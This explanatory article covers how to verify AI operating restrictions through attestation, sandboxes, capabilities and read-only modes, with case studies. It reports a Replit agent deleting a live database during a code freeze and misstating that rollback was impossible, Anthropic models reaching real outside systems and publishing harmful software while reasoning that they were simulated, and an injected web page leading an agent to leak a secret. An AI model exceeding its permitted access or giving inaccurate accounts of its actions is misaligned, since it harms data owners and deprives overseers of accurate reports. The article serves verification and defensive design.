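# Verifying that an AI system's claimed operating restrictions are actually in force

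## What it takes to confirm a restriction

An operating restriction is a limit on what an AI system may do with the data and tools it can reach. For example, a chat service may promise to keep no copy of a conversation, or a coding assistant may say that it is in read-only mode and cannot alter files. People rely on such promises when they paste medical results into a chat window or connect an assistant to a company's live database. The promise may come from the operator, the party that runs the machines the AI system works on. It may also be a self-report, which comes from the AI system or its interface as a sentence in a reply or a label on the screen. A verifier is any person, device or body that checks whether the restriction is in force without relying on the word of the operator or the AI system.

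In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers, who were then publishing non-binding ethics principles, to make what they called "verifiable claims". These are falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. One of their examples was a user who wants to check a translation service's advertised privacy before giving it sensitive documents. Their standard is looser than mathematical proof, which suits operating restrictions because the evidence for them always rests on some assumption about hardware or people.

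### "Nothing is recorded" and "nothing is changed"

Most restrictions are claims either that the system keeps no prompts, replies or anything derived from them after a conversation ends, or that it leaves files, databases, accounts and settings unchanged. A system can meet one restriction and violate the other. For example, a read-only assistant may log every file it opens, and a chat service that keeps no logs may still delete a calendar entry.

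The claims "nothing is recorded" and "nothing is changed" are hard to prove because each denies that something happens anywhere. One stored copy disproves "nothing is recorded", but an inspector who finds none may have missed a copy in a cache, a crash report, a backup or the files of an outside monitoring firm. "Nothing is changed" is a little easier to check because the owner of the data can compare files before and after, though this covers only the files compared. Recording leaves the original intact and puts the copy on somebody else's disk, so the user has nothing to compare.

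Real promises also have exceptions, which a verifier has to know before checking anything. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI tells eligible business customers that it does not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A footnote makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting. OpenAI also previewed an automated safety review that sends the company the category and severity of suspected misuse without the underlying text. Whether such a signal counts as a record depends on the definition. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict one that counts summaries, search queries and diagnostic results as data derived from a user. By that definition, a verifier has to confirm that nothing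 leaves except the items listed in the claim.

### Why self-report is weak evidence

A language model produces text from its context: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the output of any tools. The host's disks, network connections and logging settings are not in that context unless somebody has put a description of them there. Suppose the operator's instructions state that logging is off, and a technician later switches logging on without editing the instructions. The model receives exactly the same text as before, so it is exactly as likely to answer "I keep no record of this chat". In terms of probability, the weight of the answer as evidence is the ratio

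P(answer | logging off) / P(answer | logging on),

and with identical contexts this ratio is 1. The answer should not move anyone's opinion in either direction. An agent with a tool that reads the host's settings can do better, but then the evidence is the tool's output, and the operator controls the tool.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason for discounting what models report about their inner states. Human writing is full of first-person descriptions, and a model trained on it can produce such descriptions without any link to itself or its present situation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and breaking policies while using tools, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was +0.04. It rose to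 +0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour just as well, at +0.28. For harmful behaviours, models also predicted rates for themselves about 0.15 lower than for a generic agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of this tests knowledge of a server's settings, but a model that can barely predict its own behaviour is a poor source of evidence about a disk in a data centre.

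A reply can also leave out a breach that the system committed. In a demonstration with synthetic data, Shiina and colleagues gave an agent a secret and told it not to pass the secret on. Later they asked it for a café's opening hours. The agent fetched a web page that contained a hostile instruction, sent the secret to an outside address, and gave only the opening hours in its final answer. A user who judged by that answer would have concluded that the restriction had held.

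### Three questions for any evidence

Evidence that does not depend on self-report has to settle three questions:

1. Does the software contain the restriction?
2. Is that software what is running?
3. Can anything outside the software break the restriction?

A chat service that promises to keep no logs could still record users' messages in at least three ways. The operator could publish source code that doesn't log messages but run a different program. The operator could run the published program, but that program could save users' text in error reports. Or the published program could be in use and save nothing, while another server in front of it copies each incoming message. Even if an auditor rules out two of these, the operator could still be storing full transcripts through the third.

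Human auditors can work on all three, given enough access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They also warn that an accurate finding may mislead within days or weeks because the systems change so often. A user about to send a message needs evidence about the receiving machine as it is at that moment, and special hardware can supply some of that evidence.

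### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) cannot read or alter what is inside. Some enclaves hold a single small program, while those built on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP hold a whole virtual machine. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues noted that enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware and urged industry to develop comparable protection for specialised AI chips. Enclave protection has since become available on the graphics processors that run large models, and Shiina and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100 with it switched on.

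An outsider cannot tell from isolation alone which program is running inside. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and anyone with the right certificates can check the signature from a distance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for this process on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The machine under examination is the attester, and its signed statement is the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from software it has reason to trust. A relying party then decides what to do with the result. In a chat service, the user's app can be both the verifier and the relying party.

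H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The enclave generates a pair of keys, publishes the public key *pk* and keeps the private key inside the enclave. The hardware holds its own signing key K, and the chip's maker vouches for K with a chain of certificates.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
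2. The hardware computes the measurement *m* = H(code, settings) over what it loaded into the enclave. It then signs three things together: *s* = Sign_K(*m*, *n*, H(*pk*)).
3. The verifier follows the certificates from K up to the maker's published root and checks the signature *s*. It checks that *n* is the number it sent, that *m* equals the reference value *m\**, and that the hash of the key it has received equals the signed H(*pk*).
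4. If every check passes, the verifier encrypts its message to *pk*. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

Each check prevents a particular deception. The certificates expose a program that only imitates an enclave. The nonce exposes an old attestation, saved before the operator changed the software. Comparing *m* with *m\** exposes a different program running on genuine hardware. Without the hash of the key, an operator could forward a genuine attestation from a real enclave, substitute its own key for the enclave's, and then read everything. In working systems, the user and the enclave usually set up an encrypted connection, and the signed hash covers the certificate of that connection. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* to build AEGIS, a relay that passes messages between coding agents and the companies that provide their models. Their client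 also rejects an enclave in debugging mode, where the attestation contains zeros instead of real measurements.

An actual attestation document looks much like the notation. The format that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes for its Nitro enclaves contains a set of measurements, the signing certificate and the certificates above it. It also has optional fields for a public key and a nonce, but a verifier that leaves out the nonce loses the protection against old attestations. The measurement consists of several hashes, of which AWS lists six, and the first is computed over the enclave's image file.

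On many machines the measurements form a chain, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system. No earlier layer can measure the first one, so someone has to vouch for it, typically the manufacturer. The hardware key and its maker together are the root of trust, and every later step depends on the maker being honest and on both being secure.

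### What the procedure establishes for one chat request

Suppose a user types a question about a blood test into an app whose operator promises to keep no record. The app sends *n*, receives the signed statement, makes its comparisons and encrypts the question to *pk*. The operator's other servers relay the message only as ciphertext. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing use variants of this exchange.

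Xie and colleagues contrast a client that refuses to send until the checks pass with one that verifies after it has received the answer. The second client has already given its text away, so a failed check comes too late to protect it. Even with the first client, the host in AEGIS still sees the length and timing of messages, the account and the number of tokens. A promise that nothing at all is recorded would have to cover this information by some other means.

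The user has learned that a program with measurement *m\** holds the private key. Suppose the programmers had included a line that copies every question to an outside disk. The program's measurement would differ from a clean version's but be equally valid, and if the operator had published it as the reference value, all the checks would pass. Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about enclaves, which run whatever code they receive. The enclave also doesn't stop data from going out. Shiina and colleagues note that a program in a protected virtual machine can use the network and write to disk like any other, unless its own code or configuration prevents it.

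Attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about the computation that follows, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out for small devices such as sensors. In a stronger technique, proof of execution, the hardware monitors a particular function as it runs and issues evidence only if the function finishes without interference.

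The system's designers choose what the measurement *m* covers, and anything left out can change without the verifier noticing. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) includes the model's weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template in the measurement, along with the program that runs them. A grant applicant could then confirm that the approved model and rubric had processed the application, but the attestation would not show whether the rubric was fair.

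### Connecting the measurement to code that people can read

Attestation therefore reliably identifies what is running, but only by its hash. Someone still has to match the hash to source code and read that code. An operator that only announces *m\** has shown that it runs the software it claims to run, but this is of little use if nobody else knows what that software is. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest whenever the same body runs a system and maintains its reference values, and would prefer an independent custodian for those values.

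A reproducible build lets anyone check that the program the enclave loads was compiled from the source code people read. Two compilations of the same source often differ in small ways, such as embedded dates. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who applies the published recipe R to the published source *c* gets the identical program and can confirm that Build(*c*, R) = *m\**. Someone still has to read the source. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted path of AEGIS to 851 lines so that a customer, or the customer's own coding agent, could review it. In a pilot, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in the code and had two commercial coding agents look for them. One found eight and the other found all ten. That is encouraging for a cheap audit, but a universal claim such as "nothing is recorded" is demanding, because one overlooked line that writes to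 a disk is enough to make it false.

A transparency log addresses the risk that an operator shows auditors one version of its software and gives certain users another. The log is a public list of the versions the operator may run, and entries can only be added at the end. It usually rests on a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which a change to any entry alters the single hash at the top. If the user's app refuses any software whose measurement, or fingerprint, is missing from the log, the operator can still run a harmful version, but it must first publish that version's fingerprint where anyone can see it and ask for the source code. Shiina and colleagues describe two ways the log's keeper could cheat. It could show different histories to different readers (a split view) or present an old history as the current one (a rollback). With an ordinary log, detecting either depends on readers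 comparing what they see or on independent witnesses.

### Limiting what the code can reach

Reading every line of a large program is impractical, and a language model's behavior isn't written in lines of code that a verifier could read. The alternative is to restrict what the software can access, so that the verifier has to trust the barrier but can worry less about the software behind it. This approach matters most for confirming the restriction "nothing is changed".

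A sandbox limits which files, networks and tools a program can reach. Sandboxes are often built with WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, whose runtime lets a program access files or the network only through controlled interfaces. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sandbox to protect verifiers. Each make of enclave has its own evidence format, and a bug in the code that reads one format could compromise the whole verifier, so *TrustMee* confines that code to the sandbox. This protection depends on the runtime and its compiler working correctly. Attestation can also cover a sandbox's settings. Shiina and colleagues give their inference containers a read-only file system, keep temporary files in memory, and include the container policy in what the hardware measures, so a remote user can confirm the sandbox's restrictions as well as the program.

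Without a barrier, a program normally has ambient authority, meaning it holds all the rights of the account it runs under, whatever its task. A coding assistant that a developer starts from a terminal can delete anything the developer can delete, even if its job is to read one folder. "Read-only mode" then means only that the assistant does not write, although it still could. Some operators add a guardrail, a program that checks or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail leaves the assistant's authority in place, so it has to detect each forbidden action as it comes up.

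Capabilities restrict a program by limiting the authority it holds. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it, such as reading one folder. A program that holds only that token cannot write to the folder, or even refer to the one next to it. This simplifies verification, because the verifier can check which tokens the program holds and who can give it more, instead of predicting what the program might do.

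CORDE, a system built by Shiina and colleagues, applies a similar idea to information. Its agent may send a user's data outside only after a ledger, running in a separate enclave, has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The function that sends data accepts only a special value, which the software issues once the ledger has confirmed the entry. Much like a capability, the value is valid for one recipient and one use. The designers ran an automated analysis of the agent's code to look for ways around this rule. It covered 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes, but did not extend into certain trusted components, including the software that runs the model. In their benchmark, all 13,402 outgoing tool requests matched an entry in the ledger, and the average task took 0.44% longer. The promise that nothing leaves without an entry the user can inspect is weaker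 than a promise that nothing leaves at all, but it allows the agent to search the web, and a user can check it.

### What lies outside the software

Even if the running software contains a restriction, something else may be able to defeat it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the code in the enclave, the processor that isolates it and the verifier's own checking program. The guarantee also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracts that key can sign any measurement they like, and the TEE.fail attack of 2025 showed that physical access to a machine can be enough to extract it. The guarantees given by Xie and colleagues and by Shiina and colleagues don't cover side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

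This assumption is hard to accept for a restriction on an AI service, because the operator usually has physical access to the machine, and the verifier is trying not to rely on the operator's word. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and found none adequate against a highly capable operator with the resources of a state. Verification is more likely to work against an ordinary company, because the company would have to tamper with its own hardware and keep the tampering secret.

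A restriction can also apply only inside the enclave. AEGIS hides messages from the company that runs the relay, but delivers them in readable form to the model provider, whose ordinary server offers no attestation. A user can confirm that the relay's code keeps no copy of the messages, but no check on the relay can show whether the provider keeps them.

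## Three restrictions that were only stated: Replit, OpenAI and Anthropic

Many operating restrictions have neither attestation nor a sandbox behind them. They exist only as written instructions to an AI system or promises to its users, and people assume that they hold. Three such restrictions failed publicly in 2025 and 2026. A coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. A US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that the company had promised to delete. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during security tests, but they did. The cases differ in who asserted the restriction, what was meant to enforce it and how people learned that it had failed.

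### Replit's code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which ruled out any change to the live system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the live database anyway. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

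The freeze was only an instruction. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database (the one behind the live application) and that this "should never be possible". The agent could do this because it already had permission to change that database and kept it during the freeze, which is an example of ambient authority.

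When Lemkin questioned the agent, it correctly replied that it had run unauthorised commands and violated his instructions. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The documentation was therefore better evidence than the agent, and Lemkin could not have told from the agent's replies alone which of them were true. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, but there is no reason to trust this claim about an inner state more than the claim about the rollback.

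The public record of the incident is thin and comes mostly from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built test project. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, which conflicts with Lemkin's account of the recovery. These problems don't affect the main point, because Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

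Masad announced several fixes, only some of which enforce a restriction. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. If the agent's credentials work only on the development database, a freeze on production data no longer depends on whether the agent follows instructions. The owner of the data can test this without asking the agent, by trying to write to the production database with the agent's credentials. The separation doesn't protect the code or the development database, and somebody still has to approve each change that moves from development to production.

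Replit also improved its rollback system, and Masad pointed to backups that restore a whole project with one click. These features can undo a forbidden change but don't prevent it.

The "planning" or "chat-only" mode that Masad promised is harder to classify. He said it would let users work out a strategy without risk to their code, but he did not explain in his announcement how Replit would enforce this. Removing the agent's tools for changing files and databases would create a real barrier, like the sandboxes that some coding agents use for read-only work. If Replit only added a sentence to the agent's instructions, the mode would be no better enforced than the code freeze was, though users could see the same label in either case.

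### OpenAI's promise to delete chats

Replit's agent broke a rule that its user had set. In OpenAI's case nothing malfunctioned, and the company itself wanted to keep its promise.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training models on its articles without permission. It asked the court to make OpenAI retain all ChatGPT user content indefinitely, arguing that the data might support its case, according to Neowin's *OpenAI responds to The New York Times' ChatGPT data demands*. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its servers within 30 days, and did the same with temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history. It had to keep both while the order was in force.

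The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (the API) on ordinary terms. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero-data-retention contracts, under which OpenAI should have no stored text to preserve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) describes organisations turning to these contracts in response. It adds that employees who had used a personal ChatGPT account for work might have unknowingly put their employer's information under a legal hold.

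OpenAI explained the order to its users in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), published on 5 June, 23 days after the order. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Chats Should Be Private'*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company was appealing. The appeal was unsuccessful at first, and Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order at a hearing on 26 June.

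OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began, and the company told users in an update dated 22 October. By then it also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. But the Times was still demanding that it keep a specific set of user data from April to September 2025. The April start probably reflects the 30-day delay before deletion, since chats deleted in the weeks before the order would still have been on the servers when it arrived.

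When a user deleted a chat in late May, it disappeared from their history, just as it would have in early April. That didn't show that the company had deleted the chat, and a chatbot's assurance that it keeps no record wouldn't have shown it either. People found out because the lawsuit was public and the company chose to write about it.

Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, thought that OpenAI's resistance counted against the common belief that it trains on everything users send, regardless of its promises. The resistance does seem to be evidence of the company's intentions. He also expected the order to hurt OpenAI commercially, because paying API customers could move to providers whose retention policies the court had not overridden. But a verifier can't rely on good intentions alone, because whether an operator keeps a deletion promise also depends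 on what the law lets it do, and this can change after the user has sent the text.

Remote attestation could have made the change visible, though it would not have stopped the court. If OpenAI had run its chat service in an enclave with a program that keeps no copies, it would probably have had to load a different program to obey the order. Users' apps could then have detected the new measurement and stopped sending messages. This would not have protected text that OpenAI already held.

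A later order in the same lawsuit concerned text of that sort. In November 2025 OpenAI was resisting a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. All of these chats are older than the preservation order, so OpenAI held them for other reasons. The later order exempted API customers and ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business (the new name for Team). Stuckey, writing for OpenAI, told users that the company was taking steps to comply while it challenged the demand, and had removed personally identifying information from the data.

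### Anthropic's tests without internet access

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can attack computer systems. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises in this case. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

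Here the operator made the claim to the AI system, instead of the system reporting on itself. The network settings, not the prompt, were supposed to enforce the restriction. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped expose the problem. A single successful connection to an outside address would have disproved the claim.

Anthropic's discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic started to review its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic notified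 Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected the activity.

Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data at a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software to a public registry, and the software ran on 15 outside systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. An internal research model entered a company's application but stopped after finding evidence that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

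OpenAI's models had overcome a barrier, but Anthropic's models had no barrier in their way. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* makes clear that they did not "escape". Nobody could have told from the prompt alone whether the environment was sealed or open.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a related incident that same month and detected it differently. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, and an investigation found that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no access restriction had failed. Still, network traffic is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anything the model writes. Anthropic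 acknowledges that it and Irregular could have examined their network logs and transcripts more thoroughly.

In July, Anthropic announced three incidents and dated the earliest ones to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, adds a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. For the July review, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts with internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

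The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is much stronger than July's, but Claude did most of the reading, and the experiments in the same assessment give some reason to worry about that.

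### How far the models' accounts could be trusted

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to its models' mistaken beliefs about their situation. It described the failure as closer to an operational one than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now considers the models' reasoning biased and some of their behaviour reckless.

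Several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript led to this change of view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the transcript, one at a time, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the rest.

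The model's answers also depended on when and how the researchers asked. They paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the harmful software, the figure was close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic calls this a small effect, but it is still a problem because operators most need the answer.

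The result most relevant to self-report comes from a test in which researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to the plan, adding evidence that the system was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of replies that called the target possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A verifier who relied on the model's statements would have seen a large improvement, even though its behavior hardly changed.

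Clear enough wording did have an effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the software by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. The researchers saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents. This makes a restriction less reliable if it consists of an instruction given once at the start of a long task, as a code freeze might be.

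A misleading account can also mislead the software meant to catch the problem. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A guardrail that reads an AI system's explanations therefore still relies partly on what the system says about itself.

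Another guardrail, the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks each action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise, which the guardrail was instructed to allow.

The models' statements still have some value despite these findings. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it warns that the exact percentages deserve caution because language models graded most of the outputs. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Replit's agent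 also accurately described the deletion it had carried out. Such admissions help investigators decide where to look. The reassuring statements caused trouble because they gave people and monitors a reason not to investigate.

### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its evaluations after the incidents and restarted them with new controls. Internally, a classifier now monitors for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

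Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to meet similar conditions. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. This last condition matters because in three of the four incidents the model had been unable to reach its intended target, and Anthropic says that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended way is blocked.

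The company also changed how prompts should describe boundaries, and now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The older sentence describes the environment, and if it is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The newer sentence remains a valid instruction even if somebody has left the network open. However, it doesn't block access, and the experiment with reminders suggests its influence could fade within a few turns. Verifying the sandbox before each run is the fix that would have caught the original error.

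Anthropic also found configuration errors outside Irregular's environments when it checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Models had used various errors of this kind, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

On 9 October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal use, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or a fee was supposed to protect, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world effects. They show that a limit built into a tool can be weak if the tool still has a live connection. *Anthropic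 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations.

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, the operator, which also wrote the reports. To reduce this dependence, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

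## Read-only modes in coding agents

Replit promised a planning mode without explaining what would enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic give more detail about the modes in which their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, should examine a project without changing it. Both agents can run on a developer's computer, where they read and edit files and run shell commands (text commands typed into a terminal).

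A read-only limit can be applied in three layers. The model's instructions can forbid changes. A filter, which is a kind of guardrail, can check each tool call, which is the model's request to edit a file or run a command. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the disk and the network, can block a change when a program attempts it, even if the model ignores its instructions and the filter misses the call.

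### Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what Codex can do (the sandbox mode) from when it has to ask (the approval policy). In the read-only sandbox mode, the kernel enforces the limit on the commands Codex runs. On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt framework. On Linux, it uses a tool called bubblewrap, together with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls (requests from a program to the kernel).

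The meaning of "read-only" in Codex depends on the approval policy. If the policy is "never", Codex can only read files and doesn't ask for more access. If it is "on-request", Codex can ask to edit a file, run a command or use the network, and can go ahead if the request is approved. The user normally decides, but one setting sends these requests to a reviewer agent instead. Codex may therefore still be able to change files in a "read-only" session if the user or another AI model approves.

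Codex also has a Plan mode, which is separate from the sandbox mode. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Plan Mode Mechanics*, a third-party guide, that Plan mode suppresses file changes "at the prompt level", meaning by instruction. If so, when a developer plans under the usual sandbox mode, which allows writes to the project folder, only an instruction protects the project's files. OpenAI tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch to the read-only mode.

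Even the kernel-enforced limit has a narrow scope. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, with a built-in read-only profile for commands on the local machine. The profile does not govern browser use, connectors to other apps or MCP servers, which are programs that link an agent to outside tools and data. An agent under this profile might still be able to close a support ticket through a connector. Codex can ask for approval before such calls, but this depends on the tool's own description listing side effects.

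### Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's plan mode instructs Claude to research and propose changes without making them, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Shell commands are harder to filter because the same kind of command can list files or delete them. Where Claude Code's auto mode is available, a classifier (a second AI model) reviews shell commands by default. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

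Plan mode does not block edits if the user started Claude Code with the option to switch to "bypass permissions", a mode that skips nearly all checks. Commands run during planning also skip both the classifier and the permission prompt. This happens even if the user never switches modes. The status bar still reads "plan mode on", but the plan mode instruction is almost the only restriction left.

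Anthropic also documents cases in which the mode label was wrong. Users can control a local session from a website or phone. Before version 2.1.202, some of these sessions did not report their mode, so the app could show the wrong one, although permission prompts still followed the actual mode. Current versions report most mode changes but not a switch to bypass permissions, so the app keeps showing the previous mode. Asking Claude in the chat to "go read-only, please" gives it an instruction but does not change the mode.

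Kernel enforcement comes from a separate feature, the Bash sandbox, which is off by default. It runs on macOS and Linux, and on Windows only through a built-in Linux environment. Commands inside it can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, so it isn't a read-only mode, though the owner can block writes to particular paths. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. For a single boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. If the owner makes the project folder read-only for that container, the kernel will enforce the limit on the editing tools too.

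### How the kernel refuses a write

Suppose Codex is in read-only mode on Linux and has permission to run a project's tests inside the sandbox, and one of the tests tries to overwrite a settings file.

1. Codex starts bubblewrap and hands it the test command, instead of starting the command directly.
2. Bubblewrap creates a mount namespace, which is a private view of the file system, and makes everything in it read-only. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows how the mode that permits edits then reopens the project folder for writing and closes the folder that holds its version history again. Read-only mode needs no such opening.
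3. Bubblewrap starts the tests inside this view.
4. The test makes a system call to open the settings file for writing. An ordinary program has no other way to change a file.
5. The kernel finds that the file lies on a read-only mount in this process's view. It returns the error "Read-only file system", and the file stays as it was.

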